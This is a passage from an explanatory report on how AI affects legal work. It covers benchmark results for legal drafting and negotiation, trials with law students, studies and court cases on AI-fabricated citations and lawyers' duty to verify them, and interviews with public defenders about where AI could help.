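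Two outside organizations run the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Their top results for late 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), are:

| | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
| Tasks passed | 20.8% | 27.1% |
| Criteria met | 94.4% | 96.3% |
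| Cost per task | $7.33 | $10.55 |
| AI models that grade | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Separate check for hallucinations | Yes | No |

OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes an earlier version of the first model as GPT-6 Astra with settings and tools for legal work. It says companies such as Harvey and its competitor Legora can build their own products on this version.

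The best models meet about 95% of the criteria and fail about three-quarters of the tasks. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the gap. If a task has *n* criteria and a model meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 96.3%, the model passes 27% of tasks if *n* is about 35. Real tasks vary in length and mistakes cluster, so 35 is only a convenient way to connect the two figures. With 35 criteria, other values of *p* give:

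| Criteria met | Tasks passed | Average criteria missed per task |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 11% | 2.1 |
| 96.3% | 27% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.35 |
| 99.7% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that went from meeting 96.3% of criteria to meeting 99% would pass more than twice as many tasks, so the headline score could jump without a dramatic change in ability. In this simplified case, four in five of the failed documents miss only one or two points. A lawyer could add those points in minutes, but finding them is hard because the lawyer has to know what belongs in the document, which may mean rereading the files.

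The pass rate also depends on how many criteria a task is divided into. *JudgmentBench* (2026) includes a due diligence task with 3 criteria and a task with 26 criteria, an email telling a client what it may not do between signing and completing a deal. A model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would pass the first task about 89% of the time and the second about 38%.

Penalizing hallucinations changes how models rank. In Vals AI's run, Meta's Wonder model passes 23.8% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passes 16.3%. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document with a hallucination serious enough to mislead a reader, and in its run Astra leads Wonder by 15.0% to 10.0%. Wonder averages 0.89 such hallucinations per task and Astra 0.06. The two runs also use different graders, so the penalty may not explain the whole reversal. Astra for Law, which tops the Artificial Analysis list,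 makes about one such error per 33 tasks. Hallucinations have therefore become rare for the best models when they work from supplied files, and most of their failures are omissions.

Scores have risen fast. In May 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks at about $50 each, according to Grupen and colleagues. The top score has since reached 27%. Harvey has also removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet, but those could have blocked at most 17 of the 120 tasks, too few to explain the whole rise. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't strictly comparable, though.

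Neither leaderboard gives a score for lawyers. A busy associate might also miss one point in 35, so a 27% pass rate doesn't mean that AI is 27% as good as a lawyer. Harvey sells software built on top of these models, so it has some interest in showing that the models fall short on their own. The tasks also leave out the awkward parts of a client's instructions, since the agent starts with all the relevant files and the client never forgets to mention a contract or changes the deal partway through.

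Tests by other organizations had similar results. *APEX-Agents* (2026), from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training material for AI developers, includes 160 tasks written by corporate lawyers. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 25.9% of them on the first try. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers. Artificial Analysis runs a version in which judges compare two models' outputs without knowing which model produced which, and converts the results into chess-style ratings. These ratings compare the quality of the models' work but don't measure whether a client could use it.

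Most of these tests use AI models as graders. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which also requires every part of an answer to be right, checked its AI grader against expert attorneys before relying on it.

### Earlier tests against lawyers

Most direct comparisons with lawyers are older. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compared four AI products with average independent lawyers, using questions and reference answers from eight law firms. A legal services company recruited the lawyers, who thought they were working for an ordinary client and had two weeks to respond. An AI grader marked all the answers.

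| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarizing a document | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analyzing a court transcript | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting information | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Building a timeline | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 59.4% or 65.0% |
| Researching companies' official filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The report gives two figures for Harvey's redlining score, but only one of them, 59.4%, corresponds to a whole number of the test's 69 checks (41). The lawyers passed 55. The AI products often pasted in a standard clause when the question called for a small change to an existing one. In one question, a single clause had been added to a license agreement. The lawyers found it easily, while Harvey's product also reported changes that nobody had made.

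The AI scores are probably too high, because vendors could withdraw from any task before publication, and some did. At least one vendor was also a customer of Vals AI. Even so, the pattern makes sense. AI was already ahead on tasks that required finding an answer in a document and behind on tasks that required editing the document carefully.

By October 2025 AI had also caught up with lawyers in legal research. Vals AI's *VLAIR* study put 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and a group of lawyers, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products were at least as accurate.

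Models from 2024 could already produce a convincing document. In Hemrajani's (2025) *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, law students rated work by five models and a lawyer with one year of experience on a case about an insect in a restaurant drink. On the drafting task, 61% of the students thought a person had written Claude 3's document, the same share as for the lawyer's. The models did badly on specialized research, where they often invented material.

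### AI as a negotiator

Much of a contract negotiation happens in writing, with each side marking changes on the other's draft, so AI can take part without meeting anyone. Micro1, which supplies training data to AI developers, and Crosby, an AI-based law firm, built RedlineBench to test how well AI does this. In its three fictional deals, a startup sells hiring software to much larger companies. The negotiation sometimes starts from the customer's contract and sometimes from the startup's. In one deal, the startup's instructions are to accept almost any terms to win the contract.

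Attorneys negotiated each deal over four alternating rounds and wrote criteria for the changes they considered most important. Several attorneys opened each negotiation independently to reduce the influence of any one lawyer's habits. In each round, a model receives the current contract and its side's playbook, and returns a marked-up version. Three AI judges vote on each criterion.

| Model | Opening round | Later rounds | Overall |
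|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.3% | 55–59% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.6% | 54–59% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 51–56% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.9% | 50–59% | 44.4% |

The models did worst in the opening round, when a lawyer has to decide which of a contract's many clauses are worth contesting. Attorneys agreed with one another most in that round, so differences in taste don't fully explain the low scores.

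The models also accepted changes too readily. When the attorneys thought the startup or its customer should accept a change, the models accepted it 80–99% of the time. When the attorneys would have refused, the models refused only 6–50% of the time, despite having a playbook. All four scored above 80% for helping to close the deal, but micro1 attributes this largely to their tendency to agree. For example, the supermarket's lawyer might add a promise that the bakery's owner will cover any future loss, without limit. Accepting it would help close the deal but could cost the owner the whole purchase price.

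All four models scored four to eight points lower for the startup than for its bigger customers. The startup has less bargaining power and more to lose from a long argument. The attorneys made smaller edits than the models, averaging 101 characters against 318 to 518. The models often rewrote a whole paragraph to change one point, which gives the other side more text to check for hidden changes.

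These results have limits. All four models tested now have successors. The benchmark doesn't show how one attorney would score against another's criteria, so 50% may be closer to professional work than it looks. micro1 sells the kind of training data that its findings suggest models need. Developers could probably train models to refuse more often, so this weakness may not last.

Harvey's 500 contract tasks, which Grupen and colleagues released in June 2026, also test whether an agent can judge when to ask a person, which matters to companies. In one task, a customer returns a heavily negotiated service contract with new demands. The agent has to accept the points both sides have already agreed on, keep negotiating credits for poor service, reject a right to cancel after a single bad month, and refer the choice of governing law to a person.

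Neither test includes an opponent who reacts to the model's moves. RedlineBench gives the model each round's contract as the attorneys left it, so the model's earlier moves don't affect later rounds. Grupen and colleagues test each stage separately and leave testing with a live negotiating partner to future work. They also want agents to recognize when to walk away. A purchase depends heavily on such judgments. For example, a buyer who sounds nervous on a call may be willing to pay more than the latest draft suggests.

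### Contracts without an outside lawyer

Contracting is the most common work of companies' own legal departments, according to Grupen and colleagues, and companies commonly hire outside firms for it too. A legal department that can review twice as many contracts may send fewer to those firms. Licensing rules don't prevent this, since companies can generally write their own contracts. Contract lawyers therefore have less legal protection than lawyers who argue in court, and less than court reporters have even after the recent rulings in California and Texas.

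Companies without a legal department can use AI directly. Anthropic's *Contract redlining and negotiation*, a guide to using Claude, describes how users can upload an agreement and get back its risks, suggested changes and points to negotiate. Small businesses often sign standard confidentiality agreements without reading them closely, and in those cases an AI review takes no work from a lawyer. There is little public data on how many companies have replaced lawyers in this way, so the effect on law firms' contract work is still uncertain. A company that replaces its lawyer with a chatbot loses someone to hold responsible when a clause goes wrong, which matters a great deal for a purchase but little for a confidentiality agreement.

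### How exposure varies by stage

"Drafting" covers several tasks, and AI does some of them much better than others.

| Task | How well AI does it | What keeps people in it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an earlier document | Well | The firm's files are private; there was little time to save |
| Comparing a draft with a playbook | Well on routine clauses | Someone must write and update the playbook |
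| Reading a data room | Finds many problems but misses some | The volume of files; the cost of one missed clause |
| Deciding what to ask for | Poorly so far | The client's aims, which may not be in the files |
| Holding or giving up a position | Accepts too much | Bargaining power; how the other side reacts |
| Approving the deal | Not AI's decision | The client's authority |

Better models will weaken some of these reasons, including the size of data rooms and the tendency to agree. They will help less with facts the client has never written down, and not at all with who has the authority to sign. A confidentiality agreement needs so little of that judgment that software could handle almost all of the work, with a person approving unusual terms. In the purchase of a company, AI will probably first reduce the hours people spend reading the data room, since Pereyra estimates that dozens of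 lawyers spend thousands of hours on that work in a large deal.

Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that a model doesn't have to be right 99.9% of the time to be useful to an experienced lawyer. It also raises the question of when that lawyer's review will become a quick check. A quick check is reasonable for a document that misses one point in 35 if the missed point is a minor date, but not if it is the hotel contract.

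By Remus and Levy's count, the largest law firms would save only 5% of their billed hours even if AI drafted all their contracts and wills and nobody had to check them. Those firms billed far more time for legal analysis and strategy, and some of that time probably went into deciding what the contracts should say.

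## Research memos and court filings

In Remus and Levy's data, the largest firms billed more than twice as many hours for legal writing, such as briefs, as for drafting contracts. A research memo tells a colleague what the law is, including the parts that hurt the client, while a brief argues only one side. Both depend on citations to earlier decisions, which judges generally follow. Opponents have every reason to point out mistakes in a court filing, so these errors come to light more often than errors in contracts.

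### Two trials of AI help with legal writing

The best measurements of how much AI speeds up this work come from randomized trials with law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first in the summer of 2023. Their 59 participants, students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School, watched about two hours of training videos and then did four tasks each, two with GPT-4 and two without. The tasks were

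- a complaint for a federal lawsuit,
- a contract between a homeowner and a house painter,
- a section of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk,
- a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning.

The researchers told participants to work like junior lawyers whose client wanted a low bill, and to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. Participants recorded their own time. The researchers graded the work on a 4-point scale without knowing who had used AI.

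| Task | Grade without AI | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without AI | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

GPT-4 saved a statistically significant amount of time on all four tasks, but it significantly improved grades only on the contract. Together the tasks took about 8.5 hours without AI and 6.9 hours with it, a saving of 19%. GPT-4 helped least with the memo, the longest task, for which participants had to read four court decisions and decide what they meant for the client. On the complaint and the contract, the weakest students' grades improved most, while the best students' grades hardly changed. Fast and slow workers saved about the same amount of time.

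*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool. OpenAI's o1-preview is a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI is a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a collection of legal sources and gives the language model the passages it finds to write from. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan each did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, and that the researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

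Students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six, with the strongest effects on complex tasks such as writing persuasive letters and analyzing complaints. Schwarcz and colleagues report that two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and that the tools' makers supplied free access but no money.

The productivity figures are much larger than the time savings. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports on an earlier draft, in which students using o1-preview finished five tasks 12% to 28% faster while their productivity rose by up to 140%. Finishing in 28% less time raises output per hour by only about 39%, so the rest of the gain presumably comes from counting better work as more work. The published version revised the productivity figures, so the time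 savings may have changed too. The time savings matter more for jobs, because a firm that gets better memos in nearly the same time needs nearly as many people to write them.

GPT-4 improved the grade on the painting contract more than on any other task in the earlier trial, but neither newer tool improved the quality of the later trial's only contract, a confidentiality agreement. One short contract in each trial is too little evidence to explain the difference. Both results may also matter little to firms, because their lawyers usually start from a template.

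### What students could do once AI was gone

If AI does the reading and the first draft, lawyers may understand the law less well when they later need it in court or with a client. Four Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested this in a trial they published in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year students worked on an obscure subject, restrictions that bind later owners of an object. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, sets out the four stages:

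1. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo explaining the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other worked without AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to an hour to write a memo applying the rule to a new client's problem. They could consult their first memo but not AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

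Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the students who used AI in the first stage did 50% to 70% better on it and finished sooner. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the rule less well afterward, but the students did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos.

Minnesota Law's account suggests that early use of AI strengthened the students' own reasoning. But students had their first memos beside them when they wrote the second, and the AI group's first memos were much better, which could also explain part of the result. The multiple-choice test avoids that problem, but with only six questions, it could easily miss a modest loss of understanding.

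In the last stage, students with weak memos often improved them, while those with strong memos sometimes made them worse. Schwarcz suggests the declines came from tiredness, time pressure and too much deference to the AI, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Lawyers who use AI to polish a good brief just before a deadline may run the same risk. The researchers warn that lawyers who rely on AI for years may lose skills or never develop them, which a trial lasting a few hours can't test.

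All three trials tested students, using models that have since been replaced. Newer models would probably save more drafting time. Experienced lawyers might gain less in quality than students did, since the best students in the GPT-4 trial gained little. Evidence from practicing lawyers is limited. Of the three earlier trials that Worledge and colleagues review, only one tested practicing lawyers, and it had four participants. They saved a lot of time checking dataset licenses, but the researchers did not measure the change in accuracy.

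### How AI produces false citations

The time savings in the GPT-4 trial also don't account for the risk in real briefs that a language model may invent law when it has to supply it. The researchers supplied the law for three of the four tasks, so students had to find it themselves only for the handbook section.

A US citation such as "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series, which publishes appeal court decisions. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) explains that language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next and do not reason from a store of law. Citations follow a rigid pattern, so a model can produce one that looks right but refers to no real decision. Training makes this worse because tests that count only right answers reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

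*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured language models' tendency to guess. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case and asks what that case decided. Demir removed the right answer from 1,670 of the questions and added the option "none of these" to all of them. On the altered questions, six language models still chose a wrong answer 38% to 86% of the time. Most of the six were small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models may guess less often. Guessing is dangerous in legal research because the case a lawyer hopes for often doesn't exist. For example, the bakery's lawyer might ask for a same-state decision that made a roofer pay for ruined ovens, and there might be none.

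In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the errors they found in real filings into five types, some of which take much more work to catch than others.

| Error | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | Looking up the citation and comparing names |
| The page number is wrong | Opening the decision at that page |
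| The quotation is wrong | Searching the decision for the words |
| The case does not support the point | Reading enough of the decision to understand it |

Retrieval mostly prevents the first two errors, because the model writes from decisions that a search has found and the lawyer can open. It doesn't prevent the last one, since the search may find the wrong decision or the model may misread the right one. Demir cites one study in which commercial research tools with retrieval gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Because these are different studies, comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much retrieval helps. In October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author had copied claims from an AI tool in Westlaw, a major legal database, without confirming them.

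### How often AI gets the law wrong

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code, and compared each claim in their answers with the correct answer. Depending on the system and the body of law, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the correct answer did not support, and 5% to 28% contained at least one that contradicted it.

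Long answers account for part of this. On the data protection questions, the system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 got only about 1.5% of its claims wrong, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, so a fifth of the answers had at least one error. The systems did especially badly when a question contained a false assumption, as a worried client's questions often do.

To measure how often ChatGPT gives false citations, Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models, each once the free default, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These figures count only cases that don't exist or whose names don't match, so the full error rates are higher.

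If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would contain at least one false citation about 31% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and about 87% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. A lawyer therefore can't rely on checking only a few. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and lesser-known ones, which take longer to verify.

These rates are for models that supply the law themselves. The best models rarely fabricate anything serious when they work from files they are given, as on Harvey's benchmark. Newer ChatGPT models may do better than GPT-5.1, but the rate rose after 2024, so a new release does not always lower it.

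### False citations in court

Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material AI made up. In late December 2025 it listed an estimated 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 Demir counted 2,203 matters in it, including 1,264 from 2026, or about four a day. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

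The growth figures are rough because the database adds old cases late. It listed 712 cases at the end of 2025 but now contains 939 from before 2026. It also covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that filers most often used chatbots.

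Well-resourced professionals make the same mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that prominent US law firms filed invented material as late as April 2026. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew one of his opinions that contained made-up quotations and at least one case that seems never to have existed, according to Gultekin-Várkonyi.

Counts for Britain vary with the method. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases by late October. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one of them, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that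 AI had invented.

Lawyers can repeat such errors without opening a chatbot. An English prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, cited a made-up case to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer in internet search results. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory," according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

### The duty to check

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before AI. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry and vouch that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel applied that rule to sanction two New York lawyers whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. It was the first famous case of this kind. Hicks quotes Castel's reasoning that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law.'"

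The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory because states set the binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers may use AI but remain responsible for the work, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, for instance, might not need to reread every contract it summarizes. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for the time they spend instructing the tool and checking its output, but not for the time it saves them.

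Courts have been stricter about citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had also missed the false citations. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), England's High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a referral to the police.

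Some rule-makers now want to make the duty explicit. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal would make signers vouch that their citations and quotations are not fabricated, according to Demir. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a state court rule that already requires such verification.

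Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a November 2026 decision by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware about a 2025 brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed sanctions of $3,000 on only two of them. The third was local counsel, the lawyer in the court's own district who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. Receiving the brief late apparently spared him the fine, but it did not excuse him from the duty to check it.

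A $3,000 sanction may not be much of a deterrent. At an invented rate of $400 an hour, it equals seven and a half hours of a lawyer's time, which is about what a thorough check of a long brief might cost. Other judges have gone further. A New York federal judge ended a lawyer's case over false citations and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Massachusetts, a judge barred a California lawyer from a case and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. The false citations have kept coming despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

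### When checking cancels the time saved

Suppose the bakery's lawyer needs ten hours to research and write a brief with 30 citations by hand. With AI, the lawyer spends four hours giving instructions and editing the draft, which saves six hours before any checking. In this invented example, the final saving depends on how thoroughly the lawyer checks the brief.

| Check for each citation | Minutes each | Total checking | Hours saved |
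|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 hours | 6 |
| Confirm that the case exists | 2 | 1 hour | 5 |
| Find the page and compare the quotation | 6 | 3 hours | 3 |
| Read enough to confirm that it supports the point | 12 | 6 hours | 0 |
| Read the whole decision | 20 | 10 hours | −4 |

The break-even point is the time saved divided by the number of citations to check, here 360 ÷ 30 = 12 minutes per citation. If the AI cites 45 cases in the same brief, it falls to 8 minutes. If the lawyer knows half of the 30 cases well and needs to read only the other 15, it rises to 24 minutes.

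A lawyer who follows *Noland* and reads every case may therefore save little or no time by using AI on a brief like this, because a lawyer working without AI would read the cases anyway. This may be one reason AI had changed legal practice only modestly by early 2026. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), Schwarcz writes that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has in many contexts been slower than producing it directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. These lawyers check faster than others, but they also draft faster, so AI can save them less time. In a 2025 survey reported in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 35% of respondents said easier checking would do most to increase their use of AI, while 21% said better accuracy would.

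Better design can make AI output quicker to check. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Worledge and colleagues report that AI highlighting cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Highlighting lets a reader judge the original words quickly, whereas a summary is another text that may need checking. A research tool that links each sentence of a memo to its source passage could have the same advantage.

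### Whether AI could become the better checker

Software can already do some of the checking required of lawyers, although that duty is a common reason for expecting few of them to lose their jobs to AI. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents use legal databases to look for them.

| Agent | Planted errors found | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
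| GPT-5 in the researchers' own system | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code | 63% | 76% |

The GPT-5 agent found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed volumes. It also wrongly flagged a quarter of the real citations that were missing from the free database it searched. The agents would probably do better with access to commercial databases. They also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false. That share would be far lower in a typical brief, so a higher proportion of the flags would be false alarms.

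A second model can also check the first. Demir accepted a language model's answer only when another model, built to choose among options and give a confidence level, picked the same one. This halved the number of wrong citations and left the cases where the models disagreed for a person to review.

People add less to AI's work than the argument for a lasting human role assumes. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, an earlier study of law exams (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025), GPT-4 with the best instructions outperformed the average student who had access to AI. The students in the default-judgment trial hardly improved on their tool's accuracy. Neither study tested experienced lawyers. Salinas et al. (2026) come closer. They found that law professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to their colleagues' about 76% of the time, but this measures the quality of the answers, not who would catch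 a mistake in them.

Some mistakes will be harder for software to catch. Hicks mentions arguments that subtly hurt the client. The bakery's brief might cite only real cases but argue that the ovens were old and nearly worthless because that helps on one point, even though the owner is asking for their full price. Catching this requires knowing what the owner wants, though an AI with the whole file might also notice it.

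Even if AI became the better checker, the law would still require a lawyer to take responsibility for the filing. The hours this takes depend on what courts accept as a check. If software cleared 27 of the brief's 30 citations and the lawyer read only the other three, at 20 minutes each, checking would take one hour and AI would save five hours. Under *Noland*, the lawyer would have to read all 30, however reliable the software was. Courts could relax that rule, as they did in 2012 when they let lawyers leave most documents unread in suitable cases, but recent rulings and proposals point toward stricter checks. The strictest rules protect lawyers' hours partly by making AI less useful to them, and clients who pay by the hour may come to resent that.

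The weakest students gained most from GPT-4's drafts. But Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers often struggle to understand AI's answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them, and that the problem is worst for junior lawyers. Any lasting work checking AI would therefore go mainly to experienced lawyers, most of whom learned by writing memos and briefs themselves.

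AI may change how future lawyers learn. In a summer 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms between academic years, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The Minnesota trial is somewhat reassuring about these students, but all its participants had completed at least a year of law school. Schwarcz remains wary of letting first-year students use AI before they have learned the basic skills.

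## Interviews with lawyers: public defenders and other legal professionals

Trials with law students measure how much time AI saves on tasks that researchers chose in advance. They don't show how much of a lawyer's week such tasks take up, or how one task prepares a lawyer for the next, so researchers who want to know that usually interview lawyers. One of the most detailed recent studies concerns public defenders, the lawyers US governments provide for people accused of crimes who can't afford to hire one. The Supreme Court required the states to provide them in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963).

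Public defenders are a useful test of the argument that AI will handle documents while people handle clients, because they have many of both and too little time for either. In Utah, some had as many as 525 misdemeanor (minor crime) cases each, which would leave less than four hours per case in a 2,000-hour working year.

### How the Princeton researchers questioned defenders

Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the first results of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* in October 2025 and continued interviewing until March 2026. Their 17 participants were eight lawyers from public defender offices, two private lawyers who take cases by court appointment, six law professors who used to be defenders, and an investigator.

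Finding lawyers to interview was difficult. The researchers advertised widely and wrote to more than 150 lawyers, but few replied. Princeton University doesn't let researchers pay government employees, and many defender offices don't let staff accept payment, so only the private lawyers and professors could receive the $50 fee. Several office managers liked the idea, but only one office, a federal one, arranged interviews. The most overworked defenders, who would have had the least time to talk, are probably underrepresented.

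In the first part of the interviews, participants explained how they would handle a realistic case. In one example, police in Bellevue, Washington, try to stop a driver for a broken tail light, and he speeds up. After a five-minute chase, an officer says he smells marijuana, and the police search the car without a warrant. They find 50 grams of methamphetamine in 12 bags, a scale, $780 in cash and a phone with messages that seem to discuss drug sales. The driver says the drugs belong to a friend who borrowed the car that day. The researchers asked participants what they would do first, which steps take longest, and how they choose between contesting the search, bargaining with the prosecutor and going to trial. In the second part, they asked open questions about AI.

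The researchers had planned to ask mainly about legal research. Early participants said this was only part of their job, so the researchers widened the questions and sorted the answers into five areas of work. By about the tenth participant, new interviews no longer changed those areas.

### Five areas of defense work

| Area | Where participants saw a use for AI | What they would leave to people |
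|---|---|---|
| Evidence investigation | Transcribing, summarizing and searching recordings and files | Deciding what the evidence means |
| Legal research and writing | Surveying many decisions; editing drafts | Reading the cases; most of the writing |
| Client communication and support | Putting letters into plain language; charts of the legal process | Meetings; help with housing, treatment and school |
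| Courtroom representation | Preparing questions and speeches | Arguing, questioning witnesses and reacting |
| Defense strategy | Listing options and weak points in the prosecution's case | Choosing, with the client and colleagues |

Sixteen of the 17 participants wanted AI to help with evidence, and most said this was one of their most time-consuming tasks. Police body cameras produce hours of video in which little happens. One participant described prosecutors handing over 12 hours of footage, of which perhaps 10 had nothing to do with the crime. Eight wanted software that could find a particular moment, such as when an officer reads a suspect his rights. Another participant had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Three already used commercial tools for this kind of work, and one said that knowing where to fast-forward had saved two hours.

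All participants said a person must check AI's output, but the work involved varies greatly by task. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, as Cheong and colleagues point out, while confirming that AI flagged the right events in 200 hours of video could mean watching all of it. Participants said they would search a transcript for a keyword and then listen to the recording at that point. This catches a word the software got wrong but not a sentence it left out. Even so, a defender with four hours for a whole case already can't watch 12 hours of video, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect search is watching part of the recording and missing the rest.

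Many participants said research and writing took fairly little of their time, partly because offices share old motions that lawyers can adapt. Eight thought AI useful for surveying large amounts of law. One imagined asking it how every state treats a particular insanity defense, to show a judge that their own state is out of line with the others. Participants also wanted help with subjects outside the law. A defender who has to challenge a scientific method must become what one called a "mini-expert" in it, with almost no time to do so.

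For court work, AI's role was mostly in preparation, since good lawyers plan their questions for a witness in advance. One participant thought software might someday listen to an argument and suggest replies, but another objected that a lawyer can't stop mid-argument to check them. Better models would weaken that objection, but some courts ban electronic devices, and the models would still need to learn the habits of particular judges. A professor warned that students who learn from published opinions get a false idea of how judges and prosecutors behave, and a model trained on opinions could have the same problem.

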